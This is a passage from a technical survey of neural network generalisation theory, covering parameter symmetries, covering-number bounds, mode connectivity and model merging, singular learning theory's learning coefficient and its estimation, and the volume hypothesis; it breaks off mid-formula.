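Deng and colleagues next bound the covering number for networks whose weights all lie between −B and B. With S parameters, H hidden neurons and G possible reorderings, it is at most

(C/G) · ε^−(S−H),

where C depends on the architecture, B and the range of the inputs. Earlier work by Shen in 2024 had the division by G but kept the exponent at S. The proof has two main steps:

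1. One can enlarge a neuron's incoming weights until the largest reaches the limit B, and shrink its outgoing weights to compensate. This fixes one weight per hidden neuron, so a grid of settings needs only S − H dimensions.
2. Reorderings map the grid to itself, so one grid point per group of reordered copies is enough. If two neurons each have 100 possible settings, there are 10,000 ordered pairs but only 5,050 unordered ones, which is close to 10,000/2!.

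The exponent S − H, which is also the functional dimension, cannot be improved, because even a small box around a suitable setting contains an (S − H)-dimensional family of distinct functions. Covering that family takes a number of functions proportional to ε^−(S−H). The factor 1/G also appears in the lower bound for networks with one hidden layer, and for any architecture in which almost all settings are identifiable up to reordering and rescaling. It is not known which deep architectures meet that condition.

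These results extend to convolutional and residual networks. The shortcuts in a residual network add a block's input to its output, which ties their scales and orders together, so only the neurons inside each block count towards H and G. Deng and colleagues also measured this dimension in nine networks, with five random draws each. In every ReLU network it was exactly S − H, for example 2,705 in a network with 2,817 parameters and 112 hidden neurons. When they replaced ReLU with an activation that has two kinks, and the data reached both, the rescaling symmetry disappeared and the dimension rose to 2,817.

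### The gain for the 11,301-parameter network

The 11,301-parameter ReLU network has H = 200 and G = (100!)². Ignoring the constant C, the logarithm of the count at ε = 0.01 is as follows.

| Quantity | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|
| Count without symmetry, ε^−S | 52,043 |
| Reduction from rescaling, 200 × log 100 | 921 |
| Reduction from reordering, log (100!)² | 727 |
| Count with both symmetries | 50,395 |

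The number of functions falls from about 10^22,602 to about 10^21,886, a factor of 10^716, but its logarithm falls by only 3%. With 1,000 training examples, the guarantee √(log N / 2n) improves from 5.1 to 5.0, but the quantity it bounds cannot exceed 1. Reducing the guarantee to 0.1 would take about 2.5 million examples instead of 2.6 million. Including the constant makes the bound on the logarithm larger, about 249,000 if weights and inputs lie between −1 and 1.

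Deng and colleagues acknowledge that both savings are small in wide networks. In a deep network with W neurons in every layer, rescaling removes about 1/(W + 1) of the exponent. The saving is large only for small or narrow models. For example, a network with one input and one hidden layer has about three parameters per neuron, so rescaling removes about a third of the exponent.

Excess risk, the amount by which a fitted network's population loss exceeds the best in its class, behaves similarly. For losses that change at a bounded rate, Deng and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks like √((S − H)/n), or like (S − H)/n under a further condition on the noise, up to logarithms. For regression with Gaussian noise of variance σ², they also show that no method can have a worst-case excess risk much below σ²(S − H)/n as n grows. Counting duplicates more carefully can't improve on this, because S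 − H already leaves them out.

Removing duplicates does not help a worst-case analysis, because it leaves the set of functions unchanged, and a large network's set still includes the functions that fit random labels. The lower bounds contain a small constant that depends on the architecture and may make them vacuous at ε = 0.01. The true count at that tolerance could be much lower than the table suggests if many settings compute almost the same function, but exact symmetry would not be the reason.

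Symmetry alone therefore does not explain generalisation. The relabelling view could still be right about the networks that training finds, and researchers have tested this by measuring the loss at parameter settings between them.

### Paths between trained networks

Two trained networks are mode connected if a continuous path of low-loss settings joins them, and linearly mode connected if the straight line between them is such a path. Linear connectivity is usually measured by the loss barrier, the largest amount by which the loss at a point on the line exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends. In f(x) = abx, the solutions (2, ½) and (½, 2) have a barrier of about 0.16, although the hyperbola ab = 1 joins them at zero excess loss. Rescaling (½, 2) by a factor of 4 turns it into (2, ½), which removes the barrier.

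In 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. separately found low-loss paths between independently trained networks. The paths were simple curves, such as two straight segments joined at a bend, and the loss was nearly constant along them. Theus, Cabodi et al. (2025) write in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that these findings encouraged the idea that training ends in one connected region instead of many separate valleys.

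The straight line in parameter space between two independently trained networks usually passes through settings with high loss if their neurons haven't been matched first. Averaging neuron 1 of one network with neuron 1 of another makes little sense if the two detect different features. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that this mismatch fully explains the high loss. According to *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026), the conjecture is that independently trained solutions lie in a single, approximately convex, low-loss basin once their neurons are suitably ordered.

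Ainsworth and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a set of methods called Git Re-Basin. Their weight-matching method reorders the neurons of network B to bring its weights as close as possible to those of network A. The best order in one layer depends on the order in its neighbours, and finding the best combination is NP-hard. The algorithm therefore solves the matching exactly for one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats. A second method pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same inputs, and a third uses the training loss to search for a good order.

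These methods gave straight lines with no barrier for residual networks that used layer normalisation and were 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Jordan and colleagues later extended the result to networks with batch normalisation or no normalisation. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the problem they found: even after alignment, the activations of neurons in an averaged network vary too little. If two matched neurons have inputs of equal variance and correlation ρ, the average of those inputs has (1 + ρ)/2 times that variance. At a correlation of 0.5 this is 75%, and the reduction can build up from layer to layer. Jordan and colleagues corrected it by rescaling the activations.

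Deng and colleagues separated the effects of reordering and rescaling in small convolutional networks with 113,738 parameters. They trained pairs of networks on different sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The barrier was 0.52 without alignment, 0.50 with rescaling alone, and zero with reordering, whether or not rescaling was added. The average of the two networks classified 17% of test images correctly without alignment, 44% after reordering and 46% after both, while the individual networks scored about 44%. Most of the mismatch between these networks was therefore in the order of their neurons, even though, of the two symmetries, only rescaling adds dimensions to the minimiser set.

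### Transformers

Reordering is not enough for transformers. Theus and colleagues trained small vision transformers on the CIFAR image sets and small GPT-2-style language models on BookCorpus, a collection of books. They then measured the loss barrier on test data after several kinds of alignment.

| Alignment method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
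| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, with reorderings only in the residual stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotations of the residual stream | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The residual stream is the vector that each transformer layer reads from and adds to. Some transformers normalise this vector by dividing it by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation does not change. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it therefore keeps the function the same. Layer normalisation, which other transformers use, can be rewritten in this form. Theus and colleagues search for a rotation of the stream, an order for the neurons in each feed-forward layer, and a matching of the attention heads.

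A language model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the next token (a word or part of a word). A barrier of 4.35 means that, at the worst point on the line, the merged model gives the correct token about 1/77 of the probability that the originals typically give it. A barrier of 0.41 is a large improvement, but the merged model still gives the correct token only about two-thirds of that probability.

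Theus and colleagues learned the alignments by training them to lower the loss of the merged network. In the vision models this took 5 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 150 for the original training. A rotation of a 256-dimensional stream has 32,640 free parameters, which gives the training many copies to search through for one that happens to merge well. Each copy still computes exactly the original function, so the zero barriers are real, but they are weaker evidence that the two runs had found the same solution. However, learning mostly made small adjustments to the rotation that weight matching had found without using any data.

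*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports linear connectivity in another family of models, which send each input to a few of many subnetworks called experts. Matching two of these models takes an extra step, because the experts can also appear in any order.

### Low barriers between different functions

Two networks can have zero barrier between them and still compute different functions. In f(x) = abx + cx² with the single training example x = 1, y = 1, the settings (a, b, c) = (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) both fit exactly, but the first computes x and the second computes x². Every point on the straight line between them has a = 1 and b + c = 1, so it also fits exactly, and the training barrier is zero. The barrier on new data from y = x is also zero, because the loss along the line never exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends.

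Deng and colleagues trained 200 networks on separate sets of 50 handwritten digits, aligned them and averaged their weights. The individual networks had an average test accuracy of 63%, and the averaged network reached 80%. Averaging would not have improved accuracy if the aligned networks had been copies of one function. A single network trained on all 10,000 images reached 96%, so averaging recovered only part of the benefit of training on all the data.

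Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, found a smaller effect of the same kind in networks trained on the same data. They trained 100 ResNet-20 image classifiers, each 16 times the standard width, on CIFAR-10, and aligned them in 50 pairs by weight matching. Moving one network a tenth of the way towards its aligned partner raised its test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving it towards an unaligned partner lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and moving it in a random direction made almost no difference. The gain is tiny, but it appeared consistently across datasets and architectures. The aligned partner evidently contains something that the first network lacks, which would not be the case if it were only a relabelling.

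These results fit a weaker version of the relabelling view. Once aligned, trained networks are similar enough for their weights to be averaged, but they still make different predictions. Reordering units can't remove these differences, which reflect either sample-level multiplicity or slight differences in training loss.

### When neurons have fixed roles

Some architectures need no alignment, because they give each neuron a fixed role. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) study layers with weights F + D ⊙ W, where W is trainable, F and D are fixed by the architecture, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. With F = 0 and all entries of D equal to 1, this is an ordinary layer. Other choices add fixed random weights or remove some connections, so that swapping two neurons changes the function.

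Breaking the exact symmetry may have little effect in practice, because real inputs fill only a small part of the input space. Bürgin and colleagues measure how large the trainable weights must be for each neuron to compute a given feature. Suppose a neuron doesn't receive an input that carries some signal, but does receive another that carries the same signal at one-tenth of the strength. The neuron can still compute the feature with a weight ten times as large. If every neuron can compute every feature with weights of about the same size, training won't favor one assignment of features to neurons, and different runs will end up with different ones.

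Their theorems show that random missing connections alone usually leave the costs nearly equal, provided the signal is spread over many inputs. Fixed weights F work better if they are large compared with the trainable part. The cost of swapping two neurons is then roughly the squared distance between their fixed weights, counting only directions in which the inputs vary. If the inputs vary in k dimensions and the layer has m neurons, the smallest such distance scales like √k · m^(−2/k). For 1,000 neurons, the factor m^(−2/k) is about 0.76 when k = 50 but 0.001 when k = 2. When k = 2, many pairs of neurons are therefore almost interchangeable, although no exact symmetry exists.

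Deng and colleagues list all the smooth symmetries that hold for every parameter setting and every input, but many more swaps barely hurt a network's performance on the data it sees. A theory that groups only exact duplicates would treat the settings before and after such a swap as different solutions, and a theory that also groups near-duplicates would have to depend on the data.

Bürgin and colleagues also connect fixed roles to the loss barrier. If the fixed weights dominate, a ReLU neuron rarely switches on or off along the line between two trained networks, so the layer's output changes almost linearly. They prove that the barrier is small if the loss is convex in the output and the whole network's output on the line stays close to the weighted average of the outputs at the two ends. This holds even if the two networks make different predictions.

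Fixed roles can limit what a network learns. When the trainable part is small, a network with one hidden layer stays close to one with random, untrained neurons, and Bürgin and colleagues prove that it can't approximate certain functions well. An architecture that makes separate runs agree may do so by preventing them from learning much.

### Where alignment fails

Width is the clearest limit on the one-basin conjecture. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, Kiss and colleagues report that the barriers remain large after weight matching at the standard width and at twice that width. The early successes of Ainsworth and colleagues also depended on very wide networks. One possible reason is that a wide layer has room for most of the useful features, so two runs learn similar sets. Two runs of a narrow network would then learn more features that the other lacks, and reordering can't match those.

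The conjecture is only that a suitable order exists, so a failed search does not refute it. Weight matching is a heuristic and can miss such an order, since even a single layer of 16 neurons has about 2 × 10¹³ possible orders. The method can matter a lot, as in the vision transformers, where permutations alone left substantial barriers that a wider class of symmetries removed. For the language models, nobody knows whether the remaining barrier of 0.41 reflects a poor search, a missing symmetry or a real difference between the solutions.

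Width also makes the successes harder to interpret. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), widening the networks was enough to make merged models perform as well as the originals, with no reordering. If very wide networks can merge this way, a low barrier between them is weak evidence that they are relabelled copies. The conjecture's best evidence therefore comes from the networks where low barriers do least to distinguish relabelling from other explanations.

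The evidence best supports a restricted form of the conjecture, that wide networks of the same architecture, trained in similar ways, often end in regions that a suitable symmetry can bring together. This would help with merging models and comparing their neurons. It would not explain why the shared region has a low population loss, because networks that had all memorised noise in similar ways could also share a connected region.

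## The view that degeneracy sets a model's effective complexity

Rescaling removes only about 2% of the dimensions of the 11,301-parameter network, so accounting for these duplicates barely changes an estimate of its complexity. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in the 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, instead measures the volume of parameter settings that compute the best function or come close to it. When that volume is large, the model behaves like one with far fewer parameters. Watanabe's theorems are exact for Bayesian learners with very large samples. For trained networks, researchers have to estimate the effective complexity numerically, and the results depend heavily on the method.

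### How quickly the volume shrinks

Let V(ε) be the volume of all parameter settings whose excess loss is at most ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m, a positive whole number, is its multiplicity. In a regular model with d parameters, the near-optimal settings form an ellipsoid whose d axes all have lengths proportional to √ε. The volume is then proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. In singular models λ can be smaller, which means that the volume shrinks more slowly.

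For f(x) = abx with true slope 1, the excess loss ½(ab − 1)² is at most ε when ab is within √(2ε) of 1. In a bounded region, these settings form a strip along the hyperbola ab = 1. The strip's width is proportional to √ε and its length hardly changes with ε, so λ = ½ and m = 1. If the true slope is 0, the settings with |ab| ≤ √(2ε) form a cross around the two axes. In the square where a and b run from −2 to 2, the cross has area 4δ(1 + log(4/δ)), where δ = √(2ε). The factor δ again gives λ = ½, but the logarithm makes m = 2. A regular model with two parameters, such as linear regression on two uncorrelated inputs, has λ = 1.

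| Model and target | Area at ε = 0.005 | Area at ε = 0.00005 | Shrinks by a factor of | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input linear regression | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| abx, true slope 1 | 0.55 | 0.055 | 10 | ½ | 1 |
| abx, true slope 0 | 1.88 | 0.28 | 6.7 | ½ | 2 |

*The Local Learning Coefficient* describes λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a near-optimal setting when an already small ε is halved. The paper also proves that a smooth, invertible change of parameters leaves λ unchanged. For the model abx, the Hessian trace of the loss differs between (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but λ is ½ around both.

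The local learning coefficient is the value of λ in a small ball around one solution, and the global λ is the smallest local value among the best parameter settings. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) notes that a finite symmetry only multiplies the volume by a constant. The (100!)² neuron orderings of the 11,301-parameter network therefore change neither value.

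### Finding λ by changing coordinates

Most loss functions are too tangled for anyone to read λ off the formula. Hironaka proved in 1964 that new coordinates can always untangle them, provided the loss is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. This result is called resolution of singularities. In the new coordinates u₁, …, u_d, the excess loss is a product of powers, u₁^k₁ ⋯ u_d^k_d, times a factor that is never zero. The change of coordinates also distorts volume, by a factor that behaves like u₁^h₁ ⋯ u_d^h_d. Then

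λ = min (hᵢ + 1)/kᵢ,

and m is the largest number of coordinates that tie for this minimum at a single point.

The rule follows from the case of one coordinate. If u^k is at most ε, then u is at most ε^(1/k), and integrating u^h up to that limit gives a volume proportional to ε^((h+1)/k). With several coordinates, the smallest exponent dominates because its contribution shrinks most slowly, and each additional coordinate that ties for the smallest exponent contributes a factor of log(1/ε).

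For the model abx with true slope 0, the excess loss ½a²b² is already a product of powers. Both coordinates have k = 2 and h = 0, so (h + 1)/k is ½ for each and m = 2. The regular loss ½(a² + b²) is not a product, but substituting a = u and b = uv turns it into ½u²(1 + v²). The substitution scales area by u, so h = 1, k = 2 and λ = 1, as expected. Complicated losses need many such substitutions, and λ is the minimum over all of them.

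### Known values

Mathematicians have found exact values of λ for only a few kinds of network. One is reduced-rank regression, a linear network with a narrow hidden layer, which Aoyagi and Watanabe solved in 2005. A linear network with 10 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 200 weights, so d/2 is 100. Their formula gives λ = 50 if the true matrix has rank 10, λ = 47 if it has rank 5 and λ = 37.5 if it is zero.

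The value for the zero matrix comes from counting the directions that raise the loss. The network outputs zero whenever the second layer maps every output of the first layer to zero. The largest family of such settings has 125 dimensions, and each layer in it has rank 5. The other 75 directions raise the loss, and each adds ½ to the value. Aoyagi later found the values for linear networks of any depth, and these networks have become the main test cases for numerical estimates.

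Nonlinear networks can have much smaller coefficients. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound on the coefficient for networks with one hidden layer and analytic activations, and explains it as a shopping problem. If the true function is zero and there is one output, the shopper wants as many items as there are outgoing weights and has a budget equal to the number of incoming weights. The prices are the powers in the Taylor series of the activation function. The bound on 2λ is the number of items the shopper can buy, taking the cheapest first.

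For a tanh network with one input, 100 hidden neurons and no biases, the expansion of the output contains only the odd powers of the input, 1, 3, 5 and so on. The first ten of these powers add up to 100, the number of hidden neurons, so λ is at most 5, while d/2 is 100. With one input the bound equals the known exact value. The number of powers counted this way grows with the square root of the number of neurons, so quadrupling the neurons only doubles λ. With more inputs the bound can be loose. For the linear network above with a zero target, it gives 50 instead of 37.5.

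λ can therefore be much smaller than in a regular model only if a smaller network could compute the target function. If the target needs every neuron of the 11,301-parameter network, λ is about half the functional dimension, or 5,550, compared with 5,650 for a regular model with as many parameters.

Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* for deep networks whose neurons compute z^r. If r is large enough, the rank of the Jacobian drops below its maximum exactly at settings where a hidden neuron is inactive or duplicates another. They suggest this may cause a preference for simple functions, since the most degenerate settings compute the same functions as smaller networks. But the theorem gives no values of λ and does not describe training. It also requires a very large r, above 810 for a network with one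 hidden layer and a maximum width of 10.

### Free energy and prediction error

The free energy F is the negative logarithm of the evidence, the probability of the data averaged over the prior. A lower free energy means that the model accounts for the data better. Watanabe's formula is

F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where n is the number of examples and L is the average training loss at a best setting, measured as a negative log-likelihood. Leaving aside sampling noise, the argument has three steps:

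1. A setting with excess loss K has its likelihood reduced by a factor of e^(−nK). Settings with K far above 1/n therefore contribute almost nothing.
2. Settings with K below about 1/n all have a likelihood close to e^(−nL), so the evidence is roughly e^(−nL) times V(1/n).
3. Taking the negative logarithm and inserting the volume law gives the formula.

For the model abx with 10,000 examples, λ log n is 4.6, half the BIC penalty. If the true slope is 0, the log log n term subtracts 2.2 from this.

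Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) show in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that the same expression measures a message length, without reference to Bayesian belief. A sender transmits a function from the model, then uses it to encode the data. Functions that occupy more parameter volume get shorter codes. The best code of this kind is longer than the shortest possible one by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, up to a bounded term. A function is simple in this sense if imprecise parameters are enough to specify it.

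The formula also gives the expected error on new data. When a Bayesian learner averages its predictions over the posterior, its loss on the next example equals the increase in free energy from adding that example. Since λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is about λ/n, the expected excess loss is about λ/n. For a regular model this is d/(2n). With 1,000 examples, the 100-neuron tanh network with a zero target has an expected excess loss of about 0.005, while a regular model with the same number of weights (200) would have 0.1.

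This error is measured from the best possible loss. The gap between training loss and population loss also involves a second quantity, the singular fluctuation. Plummer (2026) explains in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* that the singular fluctuation equals d/2 in regular models but generally differs from λ in singular ones.

If the 11,301-parameter network has λ = 5,550 and 1,000 training examples, then λ/n is 5.55, far outside the range where the approximation works. An excess loss of 0.05 would require a λ of about 50, less than 1% of d/2. Singular learning theory can explain why large networks generalise only if networks trained on real data have λ far below d/2.

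### Choosing among solutions

The free-energy formula also applies to separate regions of parameter space. *The Local Learning Coefficient* gives a local version that replaces L and λ with their values at the best setting in a region. The region with the lower free energy holds more of the posterior probability. This choice between regions of a single model is called internal model selection.

If two regions have equal loss, the posterior shifts towards the one with the smaller learning coefficient λ as the number of examples n grows. The odds in favour of that region are proportional to n raised to the difference in λ. If the coefficients are 5 and 7, each tenfold increase in n multiplies the odds by 100. Differences in prior density and curvature also affect the odds, but by a factor that does not grow with n.

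If the losses differ, the posterior trades accuracy against degeneracy. Suppose region A has a loss lower than region B's by 0.001 but a λ higher by 5. The lower loss raises A's log posterior weight relative to B's by 0.001n, and the higher λ reduces it by 5 log n. With 10,000 examples these terms are 10 and 46, so the posterior favours the simpler region B. With 100,000 examples they are 100 and 58, so the posterior favours A. The switch comes at about 55,000 examples.

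Internal model selection therefore doesn't always favour simplicity. A sudden switch between regions resembles a phase transition in physics, and some researchers use this comparison to explain grokking, in which a network's test accuracy jumps long after it has fitted the training data. Whether gradient descent favours the same regions as a Bayesian posterior is a separate question.

### Estimating λ around a trained network

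Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model. *The Local Learning Coefficient* introduces an estimator that measures how much the loss rises when the weights move randomly near a trained setting w*:

1. Define a probability distribution over settings w, proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The first term favours low training loss, and the second keeps w close to w*. The inverse temperature β is set to 1/log n.
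2. Draw samples from this distribution with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step follows the gradient on a small batch of data, pulls the weights back towards w*, and adds Gaussian noise.
3. Average the training loss over the samples, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

The method works because random movement at inverse temperature t = nβ raises the loss by λ/t on average, if t is large. In a regular model, each of the d directions raises the loss by 1/(2t), so the total is d/(2t). A direction in which the loss grows like the fourth power of the distance adds 1/(4t), and a flat direction adds nothing. With 10,000 examples, t is about 1,086, so an average rise of 0.05 gives an estimate of 54 for λ.

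The estimator closely matched Aoyagi's exact values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. It remained accurate when it started from a solution found by stochastic gradient descent instead of a known exact solution. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared several sampling algorithms on such networks and found that versions with adaptive step sizes gave the best estimates. But these tests are weighted towards special parameter settings. At generic settings the exact value is hard to calculate, and the benchmark could include it only for networks of up to about 10,000 parameters.

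*The Local Learning Coefficient* also reports estimates of λ for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. This supports the idea that λ measures a kind of complexity that the training loss does not capture. But the true values of λ are unknown, so the estimates are mainly useful for comparing similar networks, and the experiments don't show that lower λ caused the better accuracy.

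### Errors in the estimates

The estimator's results depend on several settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the trade-off in choosing nβ. A large value reduces bias by keeping the samples near w*, but they move so little that the estimate becomes noisy. A small value lets them move into other basins, so the estimate is no longer local. The other settings have no standard values either. Across the five experiments in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, the step size ranged from 0.00001 to 0.003 and the number of steps from 400 to 2,000.

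The estimate can be wrong even with perfect sampling, because it approaches λ slowly as the inverse temperature grows. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) tests estimators on the loss u²v², which has the same shape as the loss of the model abx when the true slope is 0. Here λ is ½, but exact sampling at the paper's inverse temperature of 10,000 would give about 0.43. The gap comes from the multiplicity of 2 and shrinks only like one over the logarithm of the inverse temperature.

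A checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not a minimum, so sampling can reach settings with lower loss than the starting point, and the estimate can be negative. Imai's 2019 version avoids this by using the variance of the loss, which does not depend on a baseline. But the variance includes noise from evaluating the loss on small batches. Cai measured this noise by evaluating each setting repeatedly. In networks trained on handwritten digits, it accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40. After correction, the measure fell and then rose during training in all five runs, whereas the uncorrected variance fell between epochs 40 and 100.

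Sampling is also slow. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that SGLD estimators need many passes through the data to converge and proposes a different measure of local volume that needs only a few samples.

### Measurements in language models

Researchers have used these estimates to follow how language models develop during training. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) computed separate estimates for the parts of a two-layer transformer, varying only one part's weights at a time. The estimates tracked how its attention heads specialised. Kurumadani reports Hoogland and colleagues also found that changes in the estimate for a whole transformer marked stages of training, many of which coincided with interpretable changes in its behaviour.

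Urdshals and colleagues tested estimates of λ against compression in the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters and saved checkpoints from throughout training. They rounded every weight to one of a limited set of values and found the fewest values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Models with a larger λ should need more precise weights, because their near-optimal region is smaller. Over a large range of checkpoints, the required number of values rose linearly with the estimated λ, with an R² of 0.98.

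The result is good evidence that the estimator measures something real about large models, but it is not a precise test of the formula. The theory predicts that the number of bits per weight, the logarithm of the number of values, grows in proportion to λ. A linear relationship between λ and the number of values itself would look similar only over a narrow range. A loss increase of 0.5 is also too large for a formula that holds as ε goes to zero. Taken literally, the formula would allow at most half a bit per weight. The linear fits leave out some of the checkpoints.

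Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, ran the most detailed test. They studied Pythia-1B at all 154 checkpoints, using the task of choosing the right closing bracket in a nested sequence. They first removed or changed components to find the ones that carry out the task, without using the geometry of the loss. This identified 26 of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks). They then tested whether the geometry around each component agreed with its causal role.

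At the end of training, a component's estimated λ had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of removing that component. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the responsible components.

During training, changes in the average curvature around a component had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its effect, after adjusting for the overall loss, the size of the weights and the training step. But much of this was a trend that the whole model shared, since the correlation was almost the same (0.50) when each component's curvature was matched with the typical trajectory of all components. An estimate of λ at high inverse temperature was more specific to each component. Its changes had a correlation of 0.40 with changes in the component's own effect and 0.13 with the typical trajectory. Among the 26 components in the bracket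 circuit, however, the correlation with the component's own effect was only 0.09. Once formed, these components seem to gain influence by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain, which raises the curvature but not the number of constrained directions.

Two other findings raise doubts about what the estimates measure at this scale. Under standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. The samples therefore did not come from the neighbourhood of the trained solution. When Ji and colleagues kept the samples where the predictions barely changed, the estimate grew roughly 16-fold as the inverse temperature rose a hundredfold, instead of levelling off at a fixed λ.

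This happens because the curvatures form a continuous range, with no gap between constrained and free directions. The estimator counts ½ for each direction whose curvature exceeds a threshold, and raising the inverse temperature lowers that threshold. Terms beyond curvature contributed only about 0.03% of the estimate in a typical case, so within this region the estimate was a count of curved directions, which can be computed from the Fisher information matrix without sampling. This count can still be a useful measure of complexity, but it depends on the chosen scale and isn't the limiting exponent in Watanabe's theorems.

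### What the theorems assume

The theorems describe what happens as the number of examples n grows and the model stays fixed. Defenders argue that λ log n eventually outweighs the effect of curvature, which only changes a bounded term. Large networks may not have enough examples for this to happen. Making the loss 100 times as steep in one direction adds ½ log 100, or 2.3, to the free energy. With 1,000 examples, that direction contributes ½ log 1,000, or 3.5, to λ log n. These amounts are similar, so across thousands of directions the bounded term can matter as much as λ log n.

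The prediction error λ/n also applies only to Bayesian learners, which average over many parameter settings, whereas training produces one. The difference in error can be large, because spare neurons barely raise λ but give a best-fitting network more ways to fit noise. In Fukumizu's tanh networks with unrestricted weights, the gain in log-likelihood from a redundant neuron has no fixed limit. Defenders can reply that λ describes the shape of the loss, whatever the training algorithm, and that the coding argument of Urdshals and colleagues doesn't involve averaging, but neither reply shows that the trained network has an error of λ/n.

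Many of the exact results assume that the network can represent the true distribution, which is unrealistic for language or images. Kurumadani's bound and the coding theorem of Urdshals and colleagues both make this assumption. *The Local Learning Coefficient* does not, because it measures loss relative to the best available setting. It needs a weaker condition called relative finite variance, which considers the difference between a setting's loss and the best setting's loss on each example. The mean square of this difference must be at most a constant times its mean. This rules out two equally good settings that make different predictions, since their losses differ on individual examples but not on average. A single ReLU neuron fitted to |x| breaks the condition, because max(0, x) and max(0, −x) fit equally well.

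The volume law also requires an analytic loss; otherwise the volume need not follow a power law. For the smooth but non-analytic loss exp(−1/w²), the interval where the loss is below ε shrinks only like 1/√log(1/ε), so no positive λ describes it. ReLU is not analytic at zero, although Aoyagi has derived a learning coefficient for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Many language models use analytic activations such as GELU, so this requirement is a smaller problem for them than the need for large samples.

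Even where every assumption holds, λ depends on how the model represents its functions. The model f(x) = a⁵x can compute every line through the origin. Its λ is 1/10 when the true slope is 0 and ½ for any other slope, so the slope 0 counts as the simplest. The model f(x) = (1 + a⁵)x can compute the same lines, but its λ is 1/10 when the true slope is 1. Singular learning theory explains why a Bayesian learner predicts well when the truth is a function that its architecture makes degenerate, but not why real data should so often come from such functions.

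## The view that most parameters that fit the data generalise

Singular learning theory describes how the volume of near-optimal settings shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero, so its results hold for very large samples. Another argument compares volumes at the actual sample size. According to this argument, if we draw a network's weights at random until the network fits every training example, that network will usually predict well on new data, because far more parameter settings compute simple functions than complex ones.

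Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, call the procedure guess and check. They use the name "volume hypothesis" for the claim that, among the settings that fit the training data, those that generalise have much more volume than those that don't. Volume here means probability under a fixed distribution over weights, such as a uniform or Gaussian one. Theorists have proved versions of the hypothesis for networks much larger than the target function requires, and have proved it false in other settings.

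### Random weights favour simple functions

Suppose a and b in f(x) = abx can each be −1, 0 or 1. Of the nine settings, five compute the zero function, two compute x and two compute −x. A uniform distribution over weights therefore gives a non-uniform distribution over functions.

The volume hypothesis grew out of *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018). Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one binary output. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions of seven binary inputs, and the network can compute almost all of them. They sampled up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function came up. If all functions were equally likely, ten billion samples would almost certainly all give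 different functions. Instead, the probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), which gives the most common one a probability of about 1%. If the pattern continues down to the rarest functions, which are too rare to sample, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions were all simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could shorten the list of their 128 outputs.

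Their theoretical explanation comes from algorithmic information theory. If a simple rule maps many inputs to fewer outputs, an output of complexity K has probability at most 2^(−aK+b), where a and b depend on the rule. Complex functions therefore cannot have high probability, but the bound does not prove that any function does, so the evidence for the bias in networks is experimental.

Valle Pérez and colleagues turned the bias into an error bound by applying PAC-Bayes theory to functions instead of weights. If a learner picks at random among the functions that fit all m training examples, its expected error ε satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

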